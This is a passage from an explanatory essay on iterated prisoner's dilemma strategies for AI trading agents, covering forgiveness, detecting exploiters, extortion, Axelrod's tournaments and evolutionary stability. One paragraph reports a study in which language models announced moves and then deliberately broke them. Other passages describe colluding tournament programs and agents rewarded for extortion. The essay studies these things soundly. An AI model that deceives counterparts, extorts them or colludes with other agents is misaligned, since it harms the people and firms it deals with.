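Suppose an honest counterpart over-orders by mistake in 5% of rounds, while an exploiter over-orders in 15%. After 20 rounds, about one in thirteen honest counterparts will have over-ordered at least three times, and about one in six exploiters will have done so at most once. The agent needs about 95 rounds to keep the rates of false accusations and missed exploiters both below 5%. If it then accuses any counterpart with nine or more over-orders, it wrongly accuses 4.8% of honest counterparts and misses 4.2% of exploiters. Completing 95 rounds would take about four days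 for agents that trade every hour, but almost eight years for companies that order once a month.

An agent that updates after every round can usually decide sooner. Each over-order triples the odds that it is dealing with the exploiter, and each proper order cuts those odds by about a tenth. If the agent starts at even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 in either direction, it needs 40 to 60 rounds on average. If it excuses every over-order until then, it loses 3 points and the exploiter gains 2 with each deliberate one.

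In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who keep testing whether the others' moves fit an agreed pattern, and who switch to permanent punishment once the evidence of deviation is strong enough. They prove that deviations too small to detect also gain little. But they find that each version of their test has a weakness. One version limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but deters only exploiters who deviate the same way in every round. Another checks moves in blocks and deters any pattern of deviation, but puts no limit on false punishment over the whole relationship.

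*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) models an agent that tries to infer what its counterpart meant to do when noise flips each intended move with a known probability. At 5% noise, an agent that sees one defection should call it a slip only if it was already more than 95% sure that the counterpart meant to cooperate. The chance of a slip is 84% if the agent was 99% sure, but only 32% if it was 90% sure.

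Their rule for longer periods is easier to fool. It compares a counterpart that always means to cooperate with one that always means to defect. Over ten rounds with 5% noise and 99% confidence in each round, it attributes up to five defections to noise, so an agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting would pass as a cooperator. In their simulations, agents that inferred intentions mostly did better against tit-for-tat (TFT) than agents that took moves at face value. When two such agents met, mutual cooperation fell to a quarter of rounds as noise rose from 10% to 15%. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports that DBS, an older strategy that models its counterpart from the counterpart's moves, came first of 176 strategies in a tournament with 5% noise.

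*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how often language models break promises by accident. It tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, played in groups of five. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. Models that broke their announcements had usually planned to do so. Where deception was most common, the private plan already included the break in more than 90% of cases. In one game, however, GPT-5.2's plans included only 4.5% of its breaks. Broken announcements also weren't always hostile. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

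### Extortion

The exploiters so far follow patterns that an agent could notice and punish. William Press, a computer scientist, and Freeman Dyson, a physicist, found a subtler kind. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe "zero-determinant" strategies, which force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. An extortionate one enforces

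extortioner's average − P = χ × (counterpart's average − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Each side's surplus is what it earns above mutual defection, and the extortioner's surplus is always χ times the counterpart's.

The extortioner does this with four probabilities. The table below lists them for a factor of 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the extortioner's move first in each outcome.

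| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Counterpart's surplus | First minus three times second | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the extortioner's last move counts as 1 when it cooperated and 0 when it defected, its chance of cooperating next differs from that number by the fourth column divided by 26. Hilbe and colleagues give a proof of why this fixes the ratio between the two players' surpluses. Over many rounds, the expected changes add up to the difference between the last chance of cooperating and the first, which can't be more than 1 in either direction. The average change per round therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the average of the fourth column. So in the long run the extortioner's surplus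 is three times the counterpart's, however the counterpart plays.

A counterpart that always defects ends up with 1 point a round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner still defects in 36% of rounds, but the counterpart earns 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. Any change that raises the counterpart's score raises the extortioner's by three times as much. A learner that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will therefore move toward full cooperation. Press and Dyson ran ten simulations of such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and it ended up cooperating fully in all ten, though they did not prove that this always happens. There is also a limit to how much an extortioner can demand, because as χ grows, the counterpart's best score falls toward 1 and it has less reason to cooperate.

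A GTFT agent stands between refusing and giving in. Against the extortioner with a factor of 3, the long-run scores are as follows.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's points per round | Extortioner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTFT, q = 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Always cooperate | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The outcome depends on which side adapts. An agent that tunes its own forgiveness rate to maximise its score would move down this table until it was fully exploited. If it holds the rate at 1/3, the extortioner earns 2.62, less than the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, confirm that a counterpart can't exceed this limit by remembering more rounds than the agent does. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that hold firm in this way "unbending", and a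 profit-seeking extortioner does best against them by offering a fair split.

Refusing to give in to an extortioner fails if the extortioner never changes its strategy. Press and Dyson compare refusal to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Rejection makes sense only if the proposer may improve the offer. The extortioner must also keep to its strategy. Once the other player always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 points a round by always defecting, but that would destroy the other player's incentive to cooperate.

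### Whether people give in

Zero-determinant strategies can also be generous, meaning that the player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) finds that selection favours these generous strategies. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested both kinds against people. Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, two extortionate and two generous, without knowing that the opponent was a program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reports that the payoffs were those of the sensor game, at ten cents a point.

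The two extortioners outscored their opponents, as the theory predicts, but they earned only 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, while the two generous programs earned 2.35 and 2.37. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs, although both gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. A student who cooperated 10% less often with the stronger extortioner lost 0.11 points a round and reduced its score by 0.29.

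In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the two stronger treatments with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they faced a computer. When the students knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points and the generous program 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation. The extortioner did not outscore the generous program in any other condition.

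Two trading agents are closer to that 500-round condition than to the first experiment, because each may know that it is facing software and can play long enough to learn. The students' resistance seems to have come mostly from a sense of fairness toward another person, and a developer can't assume that an agent trained to maximise earnings will have that sense.

People who try extortion on each other have mixed success. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion worked only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, cooperation broke down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous ones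 and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. An agent has the same incentive to extort if its developer rewards it for beating counterparts rather than for what it earns.

### What each defence costs an unlucky counterpart

Every defence against exploiters also falls on counterparts that meant well. Consider an honest counterpart that makes mistakes in 5% of rounds.

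The simplest defence is a lower forgiveness rate. Cutting it from 1/3 to 0.1 reduces the agent's loss to a constant defector from 0.33 points a round to 0.1. But two generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) agents that both make 5% errors average 2.86 points a round with a rate of 1/3 and 2.67 with a rate of 0.1. The agent therefore saves 0.23 points a round against a defector and loses 0.19 with another GTFT agent, so the cut raises its average score only if nearly half or more of the agents it meets are defectors.

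An agent can also forgive less often as defections add up. Suppose it halves its forgiveness rate after each one, from 1/3 to 1/6 to 1/12 and so on. Even against a counterpart that defects forever, it will forgive less than one defection in total on average. But if an honest counterpart that plays plain TFT defects once by accident, there is a 47% chance that the agent never forgives and the cycle of retaliation never stops.

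Glynatsi and colleagues describe a version in which old defections expire. In the donation game, an agent that counts defections over the last n rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. With b = 3, c = 1 and a memory of three rounds, the highest safe chances of cooperating after zero, one, two and three defections are 1, 8/9, 7/9 and 2/3. One accidental defection then brings an 11% risk of retaliation in each of the next three rounds, instead of a 33% risk in the next round alone. The expected total penalty is the same, but the agent responds more mildly to one recent defection than to three.

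CAPRI, a strategy from *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, uses no random forgiveness. Its moves depend on the last three rounds. It punishes a defection once, accepts punishment for its own mistakes, and defects whenever those rounds fit none of its rules for cooperating.

A cap on total loss works differently because it counts points. The thermostat agent might stop forgiving once its company is three points worse off than it would have been under constant mutual defection. At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, a constant defector reaches that cap in about seven months. An honest counterpart should hardly ever reach it, since each month of cooperation puts the agent two points further ahead. But a patient exploiter that cooperates for ten months and then defects for good would take more than five years to reach it. If the cap counts only the last twelve months, that falls to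 about a year. A counterpart with a lasting software fault, such as one that confuses boxes with single sensors, would reach the cap just as an exploiter would.

Starting with small stakes limits the damage before the agent has any evidence about a counterpart, but it forgoes gains with honest ones. Suppose the agent cooperates on a tenth of the trade for five months and treats the rest as mutual defection. Against a constant defector, with a forgiveness rate of 1/3, this saves 2.1 points, but with a cooperator it gives up 9. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if more than 81% of counterparts are defectors. A smaller share would justify it when a single defection can do far more harm than a missed month of sensors, as with credit or confidential forecasts.

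An agent can also stop dealing with a counterpart that defects. If it leaves at the first defection, it will abandon 40% of honest counterparts within ten rounds. That falls to 9% if it waits for a second defection and about 1% if it waits for a third, provided it doesn't count retaliation for its own defections. Against a constant defector, an agent with a forgiveness rate of 1/3 loses 1.67 points by waiting for the third defection. With a continuation probability of 0.9, it loses about 18 points by leaving an honest counterpart if it then has nobody better to deal with, so three defections is a much better threshold than one. An exploiter that can return under a new name escapes most of the penalty of being left.

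Leaving an exploiter protects only the agents that are able to leave. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner, but the partners could not. Of the 29 people with that power, 13 became extortionate. Those 13 earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while the other 16 and their partners earned 22.1. The agent of a small supplier that depends on one large buyer is in the partners' position, so threatening to leave won't help it much.

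## Do generous strategies win computer tournaments?

So far the generous agent has faced one kind of counterpart at a time. In a computer tournament, programs with many different strategies play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against one another, and the program with the best average score wins. This is closer to dealing with strangers, provided the strangers resemble the tournament's programs.

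### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979, Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a computer tournament. He wanted to learn how to play the prisoner's dilemma well, as he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 14 entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each entry played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against a program that cooperated at random half the time. The payoffs were those of the sensor game, so two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each per match, and two that always defected earned 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest entry, tit-for-tat (TFT), which won with an average of 504 points per match.

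Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect before the last few rounds. The eight nice entries took the first eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points, while the best other entry averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they played each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs.

Of the others, Downing mattered most. It estimated how often its counterpart cooperated after a cooperation and after a defection, then chose the reply it expected to score highest. Before it had any evidence, it set both estimates at one half, in effect assuming that a stranger won't respond to how it is treated. It therefore defected in the first two rounds, and most of the nice programs never recovered from that start. TFT did, earning 597 points with Downing, because its replies soon led Downing to estimate that defecting would score worse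 than cooperating. Downing finished tenth, but Axelrod found that it would have won by a large margin if it had initially assumed that strangers were responsive. This is the tournament's most relevant result for a designer choosing a default disposition, though it concerns one program in one small field.

Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would also have won if anyone had submitted it. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample program.

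The second tournament, which Axelrod described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), drew 62 entries from people who had read his analysis of the first. To keep entrants from planning for the last round, Axelrod drew five match lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds. TFT won again. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom 15.

This time the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit-for-two-tats, and it came 24th. Other entrants had expected forgiving opponents and written programs to exploit them. Tester defects in the first round and apologises by cooperating if its opponent ever retaliates. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects every other round, which tit-for-two-tats never punishes. Tranquilizer cooperates for a dozen rounds or more before it tries an occasional defection. Tester came only 46th and Tranquilizer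 27th, but they lowered the scores of programs that left their defections unpunished.

Axelrod attributed TFT's success to being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Niceness avoids needless conflict, and retaliation discourages further defection. He called TFT forgiving because it goes back to cooperating after a single punishment. Clarity lets the other player see that it will do better by cooperating.

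### Winning without beating anyone

TFT cannot outscore its opponent in any match. It copies each of the opponent's defections one round later, so by the end the opponent has defected either as many times as TFT or once more. A player that defects while the other cooperates gains 5 points on the other, so TFT either draws or loses by exactly 5. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) loses by another 5 for every defection it forgives.

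Tit for tat (TFT) can win a tournament without outscoring its opponents in individual matches, because the ranking counts total points and programs that win matches often do so with low scores. Joss, an entry in the first tournament, plays TFT except that it defects one time in ten after its opponent has cooperated. The score table reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows that Joss outscored 12 of its 14 opponents but finished twelfth. It beat TFT by 230 points to 225, but two TFT players would have earned 600 each. Joss's first unprovoked defection started a cycle of retaliation, and a later one turned the cycle into constant mutual defection.

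An agent that buys sensors is in the same position. Its company gains nothing from the other company's having fewer.

### How much depended on the entrants

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol) and his colleagues argue that TFT's victory depended on the field, the format and the scoring. If one exploitative program, Downing, is removed from the field of 15 and the averages in their table are recalculated, TFT drops to 498 and a program by Rudy Nydegger wins with 509. Nydegger's program let far more defections pass than TFT did. With Joss it earned 374 points, while TFT earned 225, because it didn't keep the retaliation going. With Downing it earned only 158, while TFT earned 597.

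To test the format, Rapoport and colleagues split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a final. They tried all 756,756 possible splits. TFT reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and one by Stein and Rapoport won 25%. Both defect in the last two rounds, which beats TFT by 600 points to 595. This is possible only because the match length was known.

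A ranking by matches won put TFT last, but that has little bearing on an agent whose principal wants earnings. The argument about format is stronger, but it mostly concerns which nice program comes first, since the eight nice programs still won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of the second tournament's entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a version of TFT that can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. When the researchers added other strategies to the field, TFT won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer and between 61% and 75% with two to four.

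This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because nearly all the opponents were still entries people submitted in 1980, many of them designed to cooperate with TFT. On average they cooperated in 75% of rounds. In a blog post of the same title (2025), Knight calls it a mistake to generalise from a tournament whose field suited TFT so well.

The most direct evidence for generosity comes from another of their reruns, which added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, including both extortionate and generous zero-determinant strategies. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first with 2.834 points a round, followed by Borufsen's entry, GTFT with a forgiveness rate of 0.33 (2.819 points), and TFT (2.812 points). These matches had no noise. But the gap between GTFT and TFT is less than a hundredth of a point a round, and the field was still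 highly cooperative.

### Noise and generosity

In 1991, Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout held a tournament with noise among 13 strategies. TFT did rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, which the researchers defined to mean that a strategy cooperated more than its partners did. This definition is broader than a forgiveness rate, since a strategy can cooperate more than its partners without choosing any moves at random. One strategy that did well was called Nice and Forgiving.

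Knight and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise, the winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, less than the average of 65%, while TFT cooperated in 70% and fell behind. Programs that cooperated less than their opponents generally did better.

The two results come from games against different opponents. Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for a game without mistakes, so many of the programs could not recover from one, and generosity toward them was often wasted. GTFT was also not among the entries. When Wu and Axelrod added it to nearly the same set of programs in 1995, also with noise, it did well. Generosity after a mistake helps if the other side can return to cooperation, but a designer can't assume that every unfamiliar agent can do so.

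### Sixty entries from one team

A contest in 2004 marked the twentieth anniversary of this line of work. It used the usual payoffs, added noise, and allowed people to submit more than one program. Of the 223 programs entered, 60 came from a team at the University of Southampton, which took the first three places. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how the team's programs recognised one another and colluded to raise one program's score.

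The only information a program has about its opponent in such a contest is the opponent's moves, so teammates have to identify each other through a prearranged pattern of moves. After that, a helper can cooperate while the leader defects. Suppose all 59 helpers did this for one leader and defected against everyone else. The leader would earn 5 points a round from each helper, while an outsider would earn at most 1. The leader's advantage would average about one point a round across all 222 opponents, far more than any difference between TFT and its rivals. An outsider that forgave the helpers would have scored even lower.

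The result is therefore of little help in deciding how to play against independent strangers. It does show that every other tournament here relies on the assumption that each program plays for itself. A company with many purchasing agents could have some of them sacrifice points to others, and a counterpart would see only a few odd opening orders.

### Trained strategies

Volunteers have since collected more than 200 strategies in Axelrod-Python, an open-source library that allows far larger tournaments. Harper, Knight and colleagues used it to breed new strategies in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). To breed most of these, they started with 40 candidates, scored each against the library's strategies, kept the best ten, and made altered copies and combinations of those. They repeated this for 500 generations.

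They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds in each match. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best one averaged 2.955 points a round. It looks up its next move in a table, based on the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two moves.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Field | Winner | TFT | GTFT (forgiveness rate near 1/3) |
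|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's first tournament | TFT | 1st | Not entered |
| Axelrod's second tournament | TFT | 1st | Not entered |
| Second tournament plus Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | A generous zero-determinant strategy | 4th | 3rd |
| 176 strategies, no noise | Trained lookup table | Below 15th | Below 15th |
| 176 strategies, 5% noise | DBS | Below 15th | Below 15th |

Harper and colleagues entered GTFT at five forgiveness rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and no version reached the top 15, with or without noise. GTFT did poorly as a way to win, but the trained strategies had practised against many of the same programs they later met, an advantage no agent has with real strangers.

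One trained strategy bases each move only on the last round, so it can be compared directly with GTFT. It came tenth in the tournament without noise. Each outcome in this table lists the strategy's own last move first.

| Chance of cooperating after | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT with a forgiveness rate of 1/3 | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Trained strategy | 100% | 52% | 0% | 12% |

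The trained strategy is more forgiving than GTFT when an opponent stops cooperating. But once it has retaliated and the opponent goes back to cooperating, it exploits the opponent by continuing to defect until the opponent retaliates.

### Axelrod's lessons in larger fields

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper looked for what winners have in common in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024). They drew about 11,400 random selections of 3 to 195 strategies and entered each selection in four tournaments: one with a fixed match length and no noise, one that added noise, one that ended matches at random, and one that did both. No strategy did well in all four. Their main analysis covers the tournaments in which noise and the chance of a match ending were each at most 10%.

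Axelrod's advice to be nice works where matches are long and mistakes are rare. The best trained strategies never defect first. The advice fails in short matches. In an earlier analysis of the same set of tournaments, Glynatsi and Knight found that defecting strategies took over once the chance of a match ending after each round passed about 10%. With these payoffs, Tit for Tat can deter defection as long as that chance is no higher than 1/3, but only if the other player responds to incentives, and many programs in the library don't.

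Retaliation has the firmest support. In every type of tournament, strategies that tended to cooperate after mutual defection finished lower.

Glynatsi and colleagues measured something close to the forgiveness rate q, but they did not test forgiveness in Axelrod's sense, because their data cover only one previous round. Among winners of noisy tournaments, this rate clustered around one half. Without noise, and in matches that ended at random, another group of winners hardly forgave at all. Yet across all strategies, a higher rate went with a worse finish in every type of tournament, though the link was weakest in noisy tournaments with matches of fixed length. Both findings can be true if the best rate lies somewhere in the middle, because their statistical model fits only straight lines.

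One half also exceeds the sensor game's limit of one third, above which deliberate defection becomes advantageous. A strategy can exceed that limit and still win a tournament because its opponents' programs are fixed. But the developer of a rival purchasing agent could study such a strategy and reprogram the agent to exploit it.

Clarity fares worst, since complicated strategies fill the top places and TFT typically finished about a third of the way down the field in tournaments without noise. But clarity helps only if the other player can learn from it, as Downing did, and most programs in the field are fixed, so it rarely matters there. It may help more with agents that adapt to their counterparts.

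Axelrod also told players not to envy an opponent's success. Glynatsi and colleagues instead recommend being "a little bit envious", because many winners exploited weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Being more envious than that is a mistake, as Harper and colleagues' main tournament shows. A strategy that always defected outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents in individual matches but didn't reach the top 15 on points.

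The last finding, that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament, helps explain why TFT once did so well. TFT copies its opponents, so it does this automatically.

### Choosing for an unknown mix

The ranking is the least useful result of a tournament for someone designing an agent. The scores for each pair of strategies are more useful, because the designer can weight them by how likely the agent is to meet each strategy. A tournament counts every entry once, whereas most of the agents in a real market might use the same two or three strategies.

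Match length matters as much as the mix of counterparts. Suppose every counterpart plays either TFT or always defect, and 1% of all moves go wrong. The designer must choose between TFT and GTFT with a forgiveness rate of 1/3. GTFT earns more than TFT against TFT players and less against defectors. This table shows how common defectors can be before TFT becomes the better choice.

| Rounds with each counterpart | 10 | 50 | 200 |
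|---|---|---|---|
| Share of defectors at which TFT overtakes GTFT | 3% | 34% | 59% |

Over 200 rounds, the length of a match in Axelrod's first tournament, GTFT is better even if more than half of all counterparts are defectors. Over ten rounds, there is little lost cooperation for forgiveness to restore, and a few defectors are enough to make it a net loss. Two designers could therefore rightly choose different strategies from the same tournament results if one's agents trade every hour and the other's order once a month.

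No tournament can reproduce the real mix of agents that a deployed agent will meet. But a designer can rerun a tournament with the expected payoffs, error rate and match length, try several guesses about the counterparts, and prefer a strategy that does reasonably well under all of them. The ten-round figure also suggests a compromise of playing tit for tat at first and forgiving only after a long stretch of cooperation, though Craig Feathers wrote the strategy Tranquilizer to exploit that kind of patience.

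## Does generosity survive when successful strategies are copied?

The strategies in a tournament are fixed, but companies in a market replace purchasing agents that earn little with ones that earn more. A successful strategy therefore changes the mix of counterparts it will meet next. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of change. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) traces the theory to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who wanted to explain why fighting animals hold back. The theory also applies outside biology, wherever agents copy strategies with higher payoffs more often (selection) and new strategies keep appearing (mutation).

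### How copying works

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, use a common version of the model. Each of N agents plays the repeated game with all the others. An agent then compares its average score with that of another agent, picked at random, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead)),

where the lead is how much more the other agent earned. The number β is the strength of selection. If the other agent leads by half a point, the chance of switching is 50% at β = 0, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. Occasionally, at a rate u, an agent ignores the scores and adopts a random strategy. For purchasing agents, that could be a new model, a rewritten prompt or one developer's experiment.

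Luck also affects which strategies spread. In a population of N agents, a single newcomer that earns exactly what everyone else earns usually dies out, but it has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over. Theorists therefore say that selection favours a newcomer if its chance of taking over is better than 1 in N.

### The 1992 simulation

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 paper, *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, followed a varied population of strategies that respond only to the counterpart's last move. Most had two randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for after the counterpart cooperated and one for after it defected. One strategy was close to tit-for-tat (TFT). In each generation, higher-scoring strategies gained a larger share of the population.

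Strategies close to "always defect" took over first, because a random mix contains many agents that cooperate no matter how others treat them, and these are easy to exploit. Against an agent that cooperates half the time regardless, a defector averages 3 points a round, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation. But the exploited agents soon disappear, and defectors earn only 1 point a round from each other.

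That gives TFT a chance to spread. If relationships last ten rounds on average and no agent makes mistakes, TFT earns one point less than always defect against a defector, but 16 points more against a TFT agent. TFT therefore outscores always defect once it makes up more than one agent in 17. A more forgiving strategy needs a larger initial share.

| Strategy entering a population of defectors | Share it needs before it earns more than they do |
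|---|---|
| TFT | 6% |
| GTFT, forgiveness rate 0.1 | 13% |
| GTFT, forgiveness rate 0.25 | 32% |
| Always cooperate | Never |

Once the defectors are gone, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) can replace TFT because it handles mistakes better. With a 1% error rate, a single GTFT agent with a forgiveness rate of 1/3 averages 2.92 points a round among TFT agents, which average only 2.25 with each other. GTFT also took over in the simulation, and Nowak and Sigmund concluded that TFT helps cooperation get started but is not the strategy that finally prevails.

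*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reports that simulations of such strategies often follow this path. Sigmund was more cautious, telling Discover magazine that he didn't want to give the impression that generous cooperation was "the usual thing". Anyone can use htpusa's published code, *reactive-PD*, to rerun the simulation with other payoffs or population sizes and test how far the result depends on them.

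### How generous populations lose their defences

If no new strategies appear, the population can stay with generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), because the early defectors have already driven out the unconditional cooperators. If mutation continues, unconditional cooperators reappear. Among GTFT agents that make no mistakes, they earn exactly as much as GTFT does, so their share can rise by chance.

Mistakes can give an agent that never retaliates an advantage over GTFT. GTFT is safe when its generosity is below the limit, because an agent gains nothing by defecting against it. But retaliation is also defection, so a GTFT agent gains nothing by retaliating against another GTFT agent after a mistake, and an agent that never retaliates does slightly better. The table below gives long-run results in the sensor game with 1% errors.

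| Forgiveness rate of the other agents | 0 (TFT) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much more a lone unconditional cooperator earns per round | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Share of unconditional cooperators at which always defect earns the most | 49% | 44% | 37% | 24% |

When generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) has a forgiveness rate of 0.1, unconditional cooperators spread until they make up about three quarters of the population, far more than defectors need to invade. At a rate of 1/3, unconditional cooperators have almost no advantage, but a smaller share of them is enough for defectors to invade. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade when there are hardly any unconditional cooperators, because GTFT barely deters it at that rate.

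When the two strategies earn the same, a single unconditional cooperator has a 1 in 24 chance of growing to 24 agents by luck, which would be enough for defectors to invade a population of 100. In a population of 1,000, it would have to grow to about 240, which has a 1 in 240 chance of happening. But the larger population also produces ten times as many such newcomers, so its size slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

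### What theorists have proved about stability

Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. If E(A, B) is what A earns against B, then A is stable when every alternative B satisfies either E(A, A) > E(B, A), or E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B). Without mistakes, tit for tat (TFT) is not stable, because a strategy that always cooperates earns as much as TFT does, both against TFT and against itself.

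Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the iterated prisoner's dilemma when the future matters enough. Their argument relies on different new strategies appearing together. Suppose tit-for-two-tats and suspicious TFT, which defects in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move, both enter a population of TFT agents. The more forgiving tit-for-two-tats spreads because it does as well as TFT against TFT agents and better against suspicious TFT. In games that last ten rounds on average, it overlooks suspicious TFT's opening defection and earns 27 points, while TFT gets stuck in alternating retaliation and earns 24.

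Lorberbaum extended the proof in 1994 to strategies that choose at random, such as GTFT. Tkadlec and colleagues point out that this kind of instability affects defection as much as cooperation.

Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, two strategies that differ only in their response to a move nobody makes earn the same score. Mistakes ensure that every move happens eventually, so such differences affect the scores. Contrite TFT, which accepts retaliation for its own mistakes, is stable when the only mistakes are wrongly executed moves. It can retaliate without starting a feud, so always cooperate has no advantage over it. Mistakes don't protect GTFT below its limit, because they turn its tie with always cooperate into a loss.

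García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a stronger result for games without mistakes, from their earlier work. Some strategies can keep out any single newcomer that would earn more than they do. But none can keep out every sequence of newcomers, because a strategy that earns the same can spread by luck and allow another to invade. In a tit-for-tat population, for example, players who always cooperate can spread this way, and defectors can then invade.

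The same process can also lead from defection to cooperation. In a population that always defects, suspicious TFT also defects in every round, so it earns the same as the defectors and can spread by luck. Then a strategy arrives that cooperates twice before copying its counterpart. Suspicious TFT copies the newcomer's first cooperation, so both cooperate from the second round on. With an average of ten rounds, the newcomer earns more than the defectors once suspicious TFT makes up about a tenth of the population.

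García and van Veelen checked the theory with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents. Each agent was a small program whose memory had no fixed limit. Average payoffs still rose and fell as cooperation spread and collapsed, so more sophisticated strategies don't prevent these collapses. They argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated they are.

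### How long cooperation lasts

*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studied these swings in a finite population with only three strategies. The population moved from always defect to TFT, then to always cooperate, and back to always defect. Always defect was the only strategy that scored strictly higher against itself than any rival scored against it, so the standard theory of infinite populations predicts permanent defection. Yet under some conditions the population spent nearly all its time at TFT.

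A population gets out of defection by chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example in which a single tit-for-tat (TFT) agent has a 1.3% probability of taking over a population of 100 defectors. This is slightly higher than the 1% for a newcomer with no advantage, while an agent that always cooperates has a probability below 1%.

García and Traulsen object that the three-strategy model favours cooperation from the start, because two of its three strategies are cooperative. When they included every strategy that responds to the counterpart's last move, cooperation fell modestly. Some strategies that seemed pointless, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, became about as common as defecting every time. They also doubt that the algorithms of commercial AI agents will become fully transparent. If they are right, a designer can't list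 every strategy an agent might meet.

### The case for generosity

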